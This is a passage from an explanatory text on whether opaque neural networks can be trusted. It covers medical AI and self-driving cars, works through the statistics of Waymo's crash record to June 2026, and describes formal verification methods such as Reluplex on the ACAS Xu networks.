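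Medicines show that people can reasonably rely on something without knowing its mechanism. But a drug trial has advantages that a driving record lacks. Researchers assign the drug at random, so the two groups should be alike even in ways nobody thought to measure, and a clear difference in survival is probably due to the drug. The result also stays useful for a long time, because the molecule stays the same and human bodies respond to it much as they did before. A driving network meets new road layouts and new kinds of vehicle, and its maker keeps retraining it, so the maker cannot keep citing an old driving record as evidence that the current network is safe.

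Medicines and networks differ here only in degree, because the conditions in which medicines are used change too. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and London notes that the patients a doctor sees often differ from those in the trials. Medicine deals with this by continuing to monitor drugs after approval, and a carmaker can monitor its cars too. But old results become less reliable the more often the network and the roads change, whether or not anyone understands the mechanism.

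### When a doctor has to act on the answer

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the examples from medicine refute the argument for banning opaque systems, but they deny that the more accurate system is always the better choice. Patients benefit only if a system's answers lead to better treatment, and doctors decide how to use those answers. Experts often reject advice from a system they find opaque, even after seeing it perform well. A less accurate system that doctors understand may therefore do more for patients.

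Suppose doctors alone are right in 85% of cases, an opaque system in 95% and an interpretable one in 92%. If doctors follow the opaque system half the time and their own judgment otherwise, they are right in 90% of cases (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 85). If they follow the interpretable one nine times out of ten, they are right in 91.3% (0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 85). The interpretable system gives the better result despite being less accurate, provided the cases in which doctors follow its advice are typical.

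This depends on doctors making better use of systems they understand, and the evidence for that is mixed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and systems more accurate together. But Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, cites experiments in which people relied too heavily on transparent models, even when those models were less accurate, and were worse at correcting the models' mistakes. A hospital could settle the question for a particular system by comparing how patients fare with and without it, but this would again be evidence about outcomes.

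Hatherley and colleagues add that interpretable models may be almost as accurate, as Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). But their main argument hardly applies to a robotaxi. The car always follows its network's output unless another part of the system blocks it, so in the example above the 95% system would be better. The argument still applies to a human who supervises a partly automated car and has to decide when to take over.

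A driverless car acts on its own, without a person who might catch a bad decision. Blackman reviewed the arguments for and against requiring explanations in medicine, and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical systems that lack explanations.

### Trusting a process because it is reliable

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. If people can reach those ends in other ways, they have no reason to insist on interpretability. For example, an auditor can check whether a system discriminates by comparing its error rates for different groups, without examining its weights. Krishnan's conclusion depends on such alternatives, which are often available. But the auditor has to know which groups to compare, just as a tester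 of Pomerleau's network would have had to think of grouping roads by their verges.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) offer an account of what else could justify trust. They begin with a problem for explanations. Suppose a second program reports that a network identified a skin cancer from a mole's size, shape and colour. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be as opaque as the network. A third program that explained the second would raise the same problem.

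Their alternative is computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. People can establish that a process is reliable without following its steps, so they can be justified in believing the results of an opaque one. A doctor could, for instance, trust the chemotherapy dose that a program recommends because the program is reliable. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

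- comparison of the program's results with known answers and with experiments
- checks on whether the results depend on questionable assumptions in the model
- a history of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts in the field

Establishing reliability from outside is the difficult step, because a process is reliable only under certain conditions, and any one case can be described by many sets of conditions. A drive on a rainy night in Phoenix is a drive, a night drive, and a drive in rain in a city that rarely gets any. The failure rate may be different for each, and someone has to decide which one to use. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, a program that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

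Knowing what a network relies on helps with that decision. If it steers by grass, the relevant set is roads without grass verges. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity in medical systems as a problem to the extent that it hinders practical aims, such as ensuring that results hold beyond the original data. Durán and Jongsma argue that reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but they later concede more than their summary suggests. They call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for showing that an algorithm is reliable, and leave the relation between the two for another occasion.

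A justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) welcome this limit on what reliability can justify, though they still see reasons for fear. In a driverless car, nobody deliberates between the prediction and the action. The people who design and train the system have to choose in advance between braking too often and braking too late, and the system's reliability doesn't determine which risk they should accept.

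### If anyone can run it, why look inside?

Shen goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He thinks trust means little until someone specifies what they are trusting the system to do. This specification, which he calls a contract, sets out the conditions of use, the tasks, and a rule for deciding whether the system has succeeded. The degree to which a person should trust a network is then P(S = 1 | B), the probability that it fulfils the contract (S = 1) given all the available evidence about its behaviour (B). That evidence can include test results, mathematical proofs and discoveries about the network's features.

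Shen then asks how much access to a network people need in order to judge it. Some people don't know it exists, some know about it but can run it only in limited ways, some can run it whenever they like on any input, and some can also see how it works. His argument is short:

- Judging whether to trust a network means predicting whether it will fulfil its contract.
- Anyone who can run the network on any input can test it on the tasks and conditions in the contract.
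- So the ability to run it is enough, and nobody needs to see how it works.

Shen compares a network with ordinary software to show that seeing inside isn't sufficient either. A programmer can trust a few lines of code after reading them, but has to run a large program to find out what it does. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned users about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

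This argument assumes that the tester can reproduce the conditions in the contract. The tester can run a network on any input, but still has to work out which inputs to choose. Even at 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are 256^10,000 possible pictures, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of them look like static, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test. A contract for a car also covers next winter's roads, which nobody has pictures of yet.

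Shen prefers to estimate a network's performance from samples of the real conditions. When there are no such samples, performance has to be inferred from other evidence. He grants that it may take enormous effort for testing alone to justify trust, and that interpretability can reveal a weakness with little or no data. His example is a network that recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon. Once people know this, they can predict that the network will miss sauce without a spoon and report sauce where there is only a spoon.

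He adds that even dozens of discoveries that the network uses sensible features would not show that it performs well. Looking inside a network can therefore justify distrust better than it can justify trust. The image experiments fit this view. Finding the bird feeder let Neuhaus and colleagues predict mistakes, whereas teaching a network about heads and wheels barely improved its accuracy.

A carmaker can test its planner as often as it likes, but passengers and pedestrians can't. Even if Shen is right about how to judge the network, only the maker can judge it that way, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe the maker. Shen treats this as a separate problem of trust between people and says that it needs regulation and openness about engineering practices.

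### The charge of a double standard

Nobody asks a bus driver for a diagram of her brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque systems hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in order to oppose it:

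- Opaque systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
- If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
- So it is a mistake to worry about this.

The comparison itself has good support. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people are harder on algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

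For machines, Zerilli and colleagues generally recommend the kind of explanation we already accept from each other over one about the system's internal design. We explain what someone did by what they believed and wanted, as in "she braked because she saw the child and didn't want to hit him", without mentioning neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

It is easy to describe a driving network in terms of beliefs and goals, but the description may be wrong. Motional's safety driver, for example, wrongly assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. With a human driver, "she saw the cyclist" would have been a safe guess and would have helped predict what she did at the next junction. We can explain people by their beliefs and goals because these usually predict how they behave in new situations. Someone has to check whether the same is true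 of a given network.

The weaker part of the argument is therefore the claim that we should treat networks and human drivers the same because they are equally transparent. People trust human drivers because other people are much like themselves and like the millions of drivers before them. The claim would hold if that trust came instead from seeing how drivers think.

### What a licence examiner can assume

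Suppose a learner stops correctly for every pedestrian during her driving test, and all of them are on marked crossings. The examiner passes her. He can reasonably assume that she would also stop for someone in the middle of the block, a man carrying a ladder or a child in a dinosaur costume, even though the test included none of these, because anyone who can recognise a pedestrian on a crossing can recognise one elsewhere.

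The examiner can assume this without a theory of the brain because people have similar eyesight and grow up among other people, and long experience has shown where they fail as drivers. They get tired, drink, look at their phones and show off to their friends. A short test reveals little about these habits, so the law deals with them separately, through alcohol limits and penalties.

Now suppose a network takes the same test and also stops every time. It may have detected the people, or it may have learned to stop at crossings when something is on them. Say the examiner starts with a 10% suspicion that it relies on the crossings. A network of either kind would pass, so the suspicion stays at 10% after twenty pedestrians or two thousand. The same suspicion about a human learner might start at one in a million, so the gap in the test doesn't matter.

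Testing the network away from crossings would quickly change this. If a network that relies on crossings stops for one in five pedestrians elsewhere by luck, its chance of stopping for five in a row is (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Five such stops would therefore reduce the examiner's suspicion from 10% to about 1 in 28,000. The examiner can learn this without looking inside the network, so Shen is right that running it can be enough. But the examiner had to suspect the crossings first, and would still have to rule out many other cues, such as upright posture, moving legs or the time of day.

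Something similar happened on a real test, the NAVSIM benchmark, where the planner DrivoR scored almost as well as a human driver when it couldn't see any of the current traffic. An examiner would assume that a human who scored that well could see the other cars. Shen recommends starting with pessimistic beliefs about what a network can do, because networks so often learn shortcuts, and this result supports his advice.

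A network has some advantages over a human driver. It doesn't drink or get tired, and it won't drive more carefully because an examiner is watching. A licence covers one person, but a test of a network applies to every car that runs the same version on the same hardware. The maker can therefore afford to test it far more thoroughly than any learner is tested. But any fault the test misses will also be in every one of those cars.

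The examiner's confidence in human drivers also comes from experience, and examiners could gain similar experience with networks. After enough years with one family of driving networks, they might know its typical failings well enough for a short test to be informative. But the design and training method would have to stay the same for long enough, and carmakers have been changing both.

### What someone is owed after a crash

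Suppose driverless cars cut road deaths in a city from 100 a year to 50. Some of the 50 may be people who would have lived if humans had still been driving. The lower total is a strong reason to allow the cars, but a family can't learn from it why a car hit their daughter.

The argument from such cases is that a person harmed by someone else's decision is owed an explanation of it, so that they can challenge it and hold somebody responsible. A failure rate describes all the trips together and can't explain a single decision, so the maker may still owe an explanation even when the overall results are good. Even people who otherwise defend opaque systems often accept part of this argument. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors who make a mistake have to explain how they reached their decision. A Quartz article about a proposal to stop demanding explanations says that if a self-driving car kills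 someone, "we'd want to know what happened".

The claim to an explanation after a crash is mainly a moral one, because European data protection rules give it only limited support. Walmsley, in *AI and the Value of Transparency*, quotes a passage that gives people the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" and to challenge it. But the passage is about decisions based on someone's personal information, such as the refusal of a loan, and a car's failure to brake for a stranger hardly fits that description. Shen also points out that the rules cover only fully automated decisions, and that some readers think they give only a right to be informed.

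The main question is what kind of explanation we need. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct matters more than seeing how the algorithm works. This kind of explanation suits a patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis. It is less useful to a victim's family after a crash, because if the car made a mistake, there is no correct decision to justify.

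Others would explain the system's purpose. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, want the public to know what goals a system serves and how well it achieves them. In Quartz, the writer David Weinberger proposes that society decide what a system should optimise, such as speed or safety, without trying to explain each error. If a car hit a family's daughter because its maker had set it to brake less readily, to avoid needless stops, the family could learn why it happened and have someone to blame, but if the network had mistaken her for a shadow, knowing its goals would not explain the mistake.

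Defenders of the double standard argument could reply that people hurt by human drivers often get no better explanation. A driver may say "I didn't see her", which may be untrue and doesn't explain why he didn't. But he can be questioned in court, and he can apologise or go to prison. None of this makes sense for a network, so the company that built it or the one that runs it must answer for the harm.

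The company may be able to give a better answer than the driver could. Shen points out that a network always produces the same output when given the same input, including any random numbers it uses, and that no human does. Investigators can't put a driver back in the same moment to see whether he would have braked for someone in a brighter coat. With a network, they can replay the recorded images, change the coat or remove the parked van, and see whether the planned path changes. They don't need to know how the network's weights work, but they do need the sensor recordings, the random numbers and the exact version of the network that was driving. A maker that retrains its network every few weeks therefore has to keep the old versions.

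## How many miles show that a self-driving car is safe?

Replaying a crash can show why one car failed to brake, but finding out how often such cars crash requires dividing the number of crashes by the distance driven. Crash counts alone are misleading when a fleet is growing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added more cars, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

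### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. Its measured death rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher, because a fairly dangerous fleet could also have driven that far without a death by luck. The record does rule out rates so high that n miles without a death would have taken extraordinary luck.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is λ, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−λn) when λ is tiny. Statisticians usually reject a rate if the chance of seeing no deaths at that rate is below 5%. Since e^(−λn) equals 0.05 when λn = −ln 0.05, or about 2.996, the 95% upper bound on the death rate after n miles without a death is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. A fleet with no deaths in 30 million miles could therefore still have a true rate of one death per 10 million miles, roughly ten times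 the American average.

### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, examined how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are reliable. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million, the number of miles the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

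The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if nobody is killed, and they show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were the same as the human one, measuring it to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that they were safer. Testing the rate of less serious events takes far less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

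A large improvement is also much easier to detect than a small one. If a fleet's death rate were 80% below the national rate, about 580 million miles would usually be enough to show that it was safer than average. Over that distance, average drivers would cause 6.3 deaths and the fleet about 1.3. The fleet would have an 87% chance of causing two deaths or fewer, compared with 5% for average drivers.

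Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive enough miles to show that their cars were safe before releasing them. Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million miles without a human driver, but it did so by running a taxi service, so it did not have this record when it began carrying passengers.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash figures online and updates them every few months. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crash counts with a benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer with any injury (841 fewer). It counts crashes regardless of who was at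 fault.

These figures reveal the counts behind them. Before rounding, the reduction in serious crashes is 94.82%. If 94.82% of the expected number is 55, the expected number is 58, and Waymo had 3. The same calculation for injury crashes gives about 1,024 expected and 183 observed. The reduction varies with the kind of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
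| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The reduction in rear-end crashes is probably smaller because the benchmark counts both the vehicle that strikes and the vehicle that is struck. A driver who never hit anyone from behind, but was hit from behind as often as the average driver, would have about half the average number of rear-end crashes, which is close to Waymo's 48%.

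### How much of the reduction could be luck?

A safer or more dangerous fleet could also have had three serious crashes. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of k events when the long-run average is μ is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, the chance of three or fewer would be 2.5%. If it were 0.6, the chance of three or more would be 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the true average therefore runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives 1% to 15% of that rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

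This calculation treats the 58 as exact. Waymo's own intervals also allow for chance in the number of human crashes, but that hardly changes them, because the human data cover billions of miles. In Waymo's example, which uses an earlier count of 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, human data beyond 100 million miles make almost no difference to the interval. Waymo's interval for serious crashes should therefore be very close to 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, where the counts are much larger, the same Poisson calculation gives 79% to 85%.

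One more serious crash would lower the 95% to 93%. A crash that might count happened in July 2026, just after the data end. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports Waymo's account, in which a car struck a pedestrian in Los Angeles, swerved into oncoming traffic and hit a Waymo. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but under the company's rules the crash would count if the police recorded a serious injury. A missing police report could also affect the percentage, because Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

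The trend is encouraging, however. In the edition with data to December 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes over 170.7 million miles, a reduction of 35, which also implies three crashes against 38 expected. Waymo then added about 100 million miles to the record, including all its driving in Atlanta, and the count stayed at three, when human drivers would have had about 20 more. By the rule of three, having no serious crashes when about 20 were expected implies a reduction of at least 85% over the added miles alone.

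The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its benchmark implies about ten such crashes in Los Angeles, so having none is good evidence of a reduction of at least 70%. In Atlanta the benchmark implies only about two, and an average human driver would have had a 15% chance of driving the same miles without one.

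### Deaths

Waymo's record is too short to show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in Waymo's 271 million miles. Their minimum test requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven slightly fewer, and its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one in September 2025, in which a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The rider landed in front of another car and died in hospital.

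With one death instead of none in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate rises from 3/n to 4.74/n, and the distance needed to show that the rate is no higher than the national one rises from 275 to 435 million miles. The national rate is only a rough standard for city taxis, since it includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles. But even with a more suitable rate, a handful of deaths would be too few for a precise comparison. Waymo accepts this and includes deaths among serious crashes instead of reporting them separately.

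Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened with the company's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many deaths, but humans had caused all of these crashes, so simulating them can't show whether the software would get into fatal crashes that a human driver would have avoided.

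### Who computed the human benchmark, and how

Waymo's own researchers worked out the benchmark and published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. They started with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, including only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and on the kinds of street it uses. They then made several adjustments, most of which readers can check using Waymo's downloadable data.

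A fair comparison of human and robotaxi crash rates counts the vehicles in crashes, rather than the crashes, per mile driven. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as either driver. Dividing human crashes by human miles would make the robotaxi appear twice as dangerous as people when it is equally safe.

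Another adjustment allows for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for serious crashes or airbag deployments, although some of those probably go unreported too. Robotaxi companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, and their cars' sensors record what happened.

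The third adjustment is for location. Taxis spend more time in dense districts, where everyone crashes more, so Waymo weights the human crash rates by where its cars drive. Waymo (2025) reports that this raised the benchmark by 18% to 29%, depending on the outcome, when the company introduced it in 2024. Both adjustments are reasonable and favour Waymo. Without the location adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 77%, and with neither adjustment it would be about 66%.

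San Francisco also has a large influence on the result because it accounts for more than half of the 58 expected crashes. Waymo estimates the human rate of serious crashes there at 0.39 per million miles, nearly four times the rate in Phoenix. Without San Francisco, Waymo still has only one serious crash against about 25 expected. Luck would be a plausible explanation of the overall result only if the true number of expected crashes were below 9 instead of 58.

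Waymo can't adjust for some differences that make its cars look worse in comparisons with human drivers. Crashes are more common late at night, and Waymo found that night-time miles make up about four times as large a share of its driving as of the average person's, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. The mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so the benchmark doesn't account for the time of day.

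Waymo's cars are compared with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. This is the right standard for judging whether the cars make a city's streets safer than they are now. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver would need a different comparison, but Waymo says nobody publishes the crash and mileage data for it. A study by the reinsurance company Swiss Re with Waymo, which Waymo lists as under peer review, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the older cars that average drivers have explain little of the gap. An earlier, peer-reviewed study led by Swiss Re had found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, but that distance is too short to show much by itself.

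### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged whether an ordinary person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies, they kept 22%, including 64 involving driverless Waymos.

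Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own 82%, although IIHS studied an earlier period and sorted the reports itself. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and its lead author had helped write a checklist for such studies with Waymo's researchers. The agreement is good evidence that Waymo didn't get its result by choosing a convenient definition of a crash.

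The results for individual cities were less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco. Its figure is higher partly because it covers only injuries, while IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. Police records in California also miss many property-damage crashes, which makes human drivers there appear safer than they are. Missing records can't fully explain the San Francisco result, though, because Los Angeles has the same problem.

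Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more, someone hit a moving one. Fault was mixed or unclear in only four. Waymo wrote these accounts, but they are consistent with the low number of crashes at intersections and with pedestrians.

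*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports objections from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group. The group says about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers. But a driver who has very few other crashes will have a high share of rear-end crashes even without having more of them. The group's research director also calls Waymo's mileage "a drop in the bucket", since Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. The precision of a crash rate, however, depends on how many crashes the fleet has had or would have been expected to have, and hardly at all on how far everyone else drives. Waymo's mileage is too small to judge its rate of deaths, but large enough to judge its rate of injuries.

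The group's best point is that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved a car with no passengers, so there was nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash and that its airbags deploy in empty cars too. Crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82%, so empty seats can't be the main reason for the reduction. In the worst case, where only the occupied 55% of crashes could injure anyone, filling every car would raise the number of injury crashes from 183 to about 333, which is still 67% below the benchmark.

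### Driving and harm outside the comparison

The comparison covers only surface streets, although Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. The benchmark excludes human crashes on freeways, and in the edition with data to June 2026 Waymo still described its freeway mileage as too limited to analyse. The 95% reduction is therefore no evidence about driving at 65 miles per hour. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five cities gets much snow.

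Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

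Police records also leave out such vehicles, so the rule treats humans and Waymo alike. But the comparison is fair only if both cause these crashes about equally often, and they may not. Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, often stopping in the wrong place. Still, only 2 of the 78 crashes involved no contact, so including them would not change the overall figures much.

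Other faults cause no crash, so the crash figures don't include them. A Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Cars also drove into closed construction zones without hitting anything, which led to a recall (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*) and later to a ban from California's freeways.

### Does an old record apply to new software?

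Waymo adds up all its driverless miles since 2020, although it has changed its software and its cars many times. It argues that dividing the miles by version would leave too few to analyse, and that recent driving dominates the total. More than a third of the miles come from the first half of 2026. Researchers who study automatic emergency braking also combine data from different versions and different manufacturers.

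The human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a new version of Waymo's system would have to drive 3/0.21, or about 14 million, miles without a serious crash to show that it was better than human drivers. Waymo's whole fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so it could cover that distance in under four weeks. But to show that the new version was as good as the average of its predecessors, which had 3 serious crashes in 271 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 271 million miles without one. That would take more than a year, and Waymo would have replaced the version long before then.

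A new version could therefore be several times more dangerous than the last one, though still safer than human drivers, and it could take months for serious crashes to show this. Minor crashes would give an earlier warning. Waymo usually has about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. If a new version doubled that to 21, the probability of a count that high by chance alone would be about 1 in 300. But people would already have been hurt by then, so Waymo tests each version before release instead of relying on the crash record to decide whether it is ready.

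The Poisson calculation also assumes that crashes are independent. This is roughly true of human drivers, but cars with the same software can fail together. In April 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a Chinese service, stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have resulted. Counting crashes beforehand could not have revealed this risk. A fleet's average can be excellent until conditions change, as with the rule that identified cows by the grass around them.

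Waymo's crash record also reflects the whole service, not just a neural network. It depends on the layer that can block a bad path, the restrictions on where the cars may go, and the staff who remotely advise a car in situations it cannot resolve. If Waymo changed any of these, the old crash rate might no longer apply, even if the network's weights stayed the same.

### What other companies publish

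A crash rate requires both crashes and miles. American companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, but not how far their cars drive or whether anyone was at the wheel. According to IIHS, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The injury crashes in this table come from Understanding AI's count for August 2025 to mid-March 2026, and for companies other than Waymo they include cars with a safety driver aboard:

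| Operator | What outsiders can learn about crashes | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Descriptions of each crash, with data to download | Published for each city |
| Tesla | No injury crashes reported, but descriptions redacted | Not published |
| Zoox | Five injury crashes, with descriptions | Not published |
| May Mobility | Two injury crashes, with descriptions | Not published |
| Apollo Go | No public crash data from the Chinese government | More than 118 million by February 2026, as a company total |

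Apollo Go has driven enough miles for a useful comparison, but outsiders don't have its crash counts. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that Chinese censors even remove the public's posts about robotaxi crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the American system also isn't good enough for continuous monitoring if the companies expand on a large scale.

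Interpreting Tesla's clean record since August 2025 requires knowing its mileage. In Austin, where Tesla runs its service, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 920,000 miles there without an injury crash to show that its cars have a lower rate than human drivers. Outsiders can't tell from the federal reports whether Tesla has driven that far.

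## Can safety be proved without understanding the network?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls evidence from miles driven "naive at best", because it takes so many miles and changing one line of planning code would mean starting again. A guarantee can rule out certain failures before the car drives. Engineers can prove a statement about the network itself, enforce limits around it, or attach a margin of error to its predictions. None of these methods requires knowing which features the network relies on, but every guarantee depends on assumptions that may be false on the road.

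### Proving that a small change makes no difference

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For image networks, the usual property is robustness around one picture x. If f(x) is the network's answer and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, the property is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

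Testing can't prove that a network is safe, because even a small picture has far too many altered versions to try one by one. A verifier instead calculates the range of values each neuron could take across all those versions.

Suppose a network has one input x, the change in a single pixel's brightness, and two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). It outputs s = h₁ + h₂, and the car brakes if s is below 1.5. With no change, s is 0 and the car brakes. To prove that it brakes for every x from −1 to 1, a verifier could proceed like this:

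- Over the whole range of x, h₁ can be anything from 0 to 1, and so can h₂.
- Adding these ranges gives 0 to 2 for s. Some of those values are above 1.5, so this proves nothing.
- For x from −1 to 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so s is at most 1.
- For x from 0 to 1, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so s is again at most 1.

The car therefore always brakes. The first attempt failed because it ignored that the two neurons can't both be above zero. Splitting the range at zero fixed this. If the car braked only when s was below 0.9, the verifier would find a counterexample at x = 1.

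Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. Each neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In practice, their verifier could skip most of the splits, because after it had split about 10% of the neurons, the remaining ones often had only one possible state.

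### An early success in aviation

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. For an early prototype, researchers trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to reproduce the table's advice. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speed of each aircraft. The output is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

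Earlier verifiers had handled networks with 10 or 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never give the all-clear in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network contradicted the original table, a fault that its developers planned to correct by retraining. Proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four.

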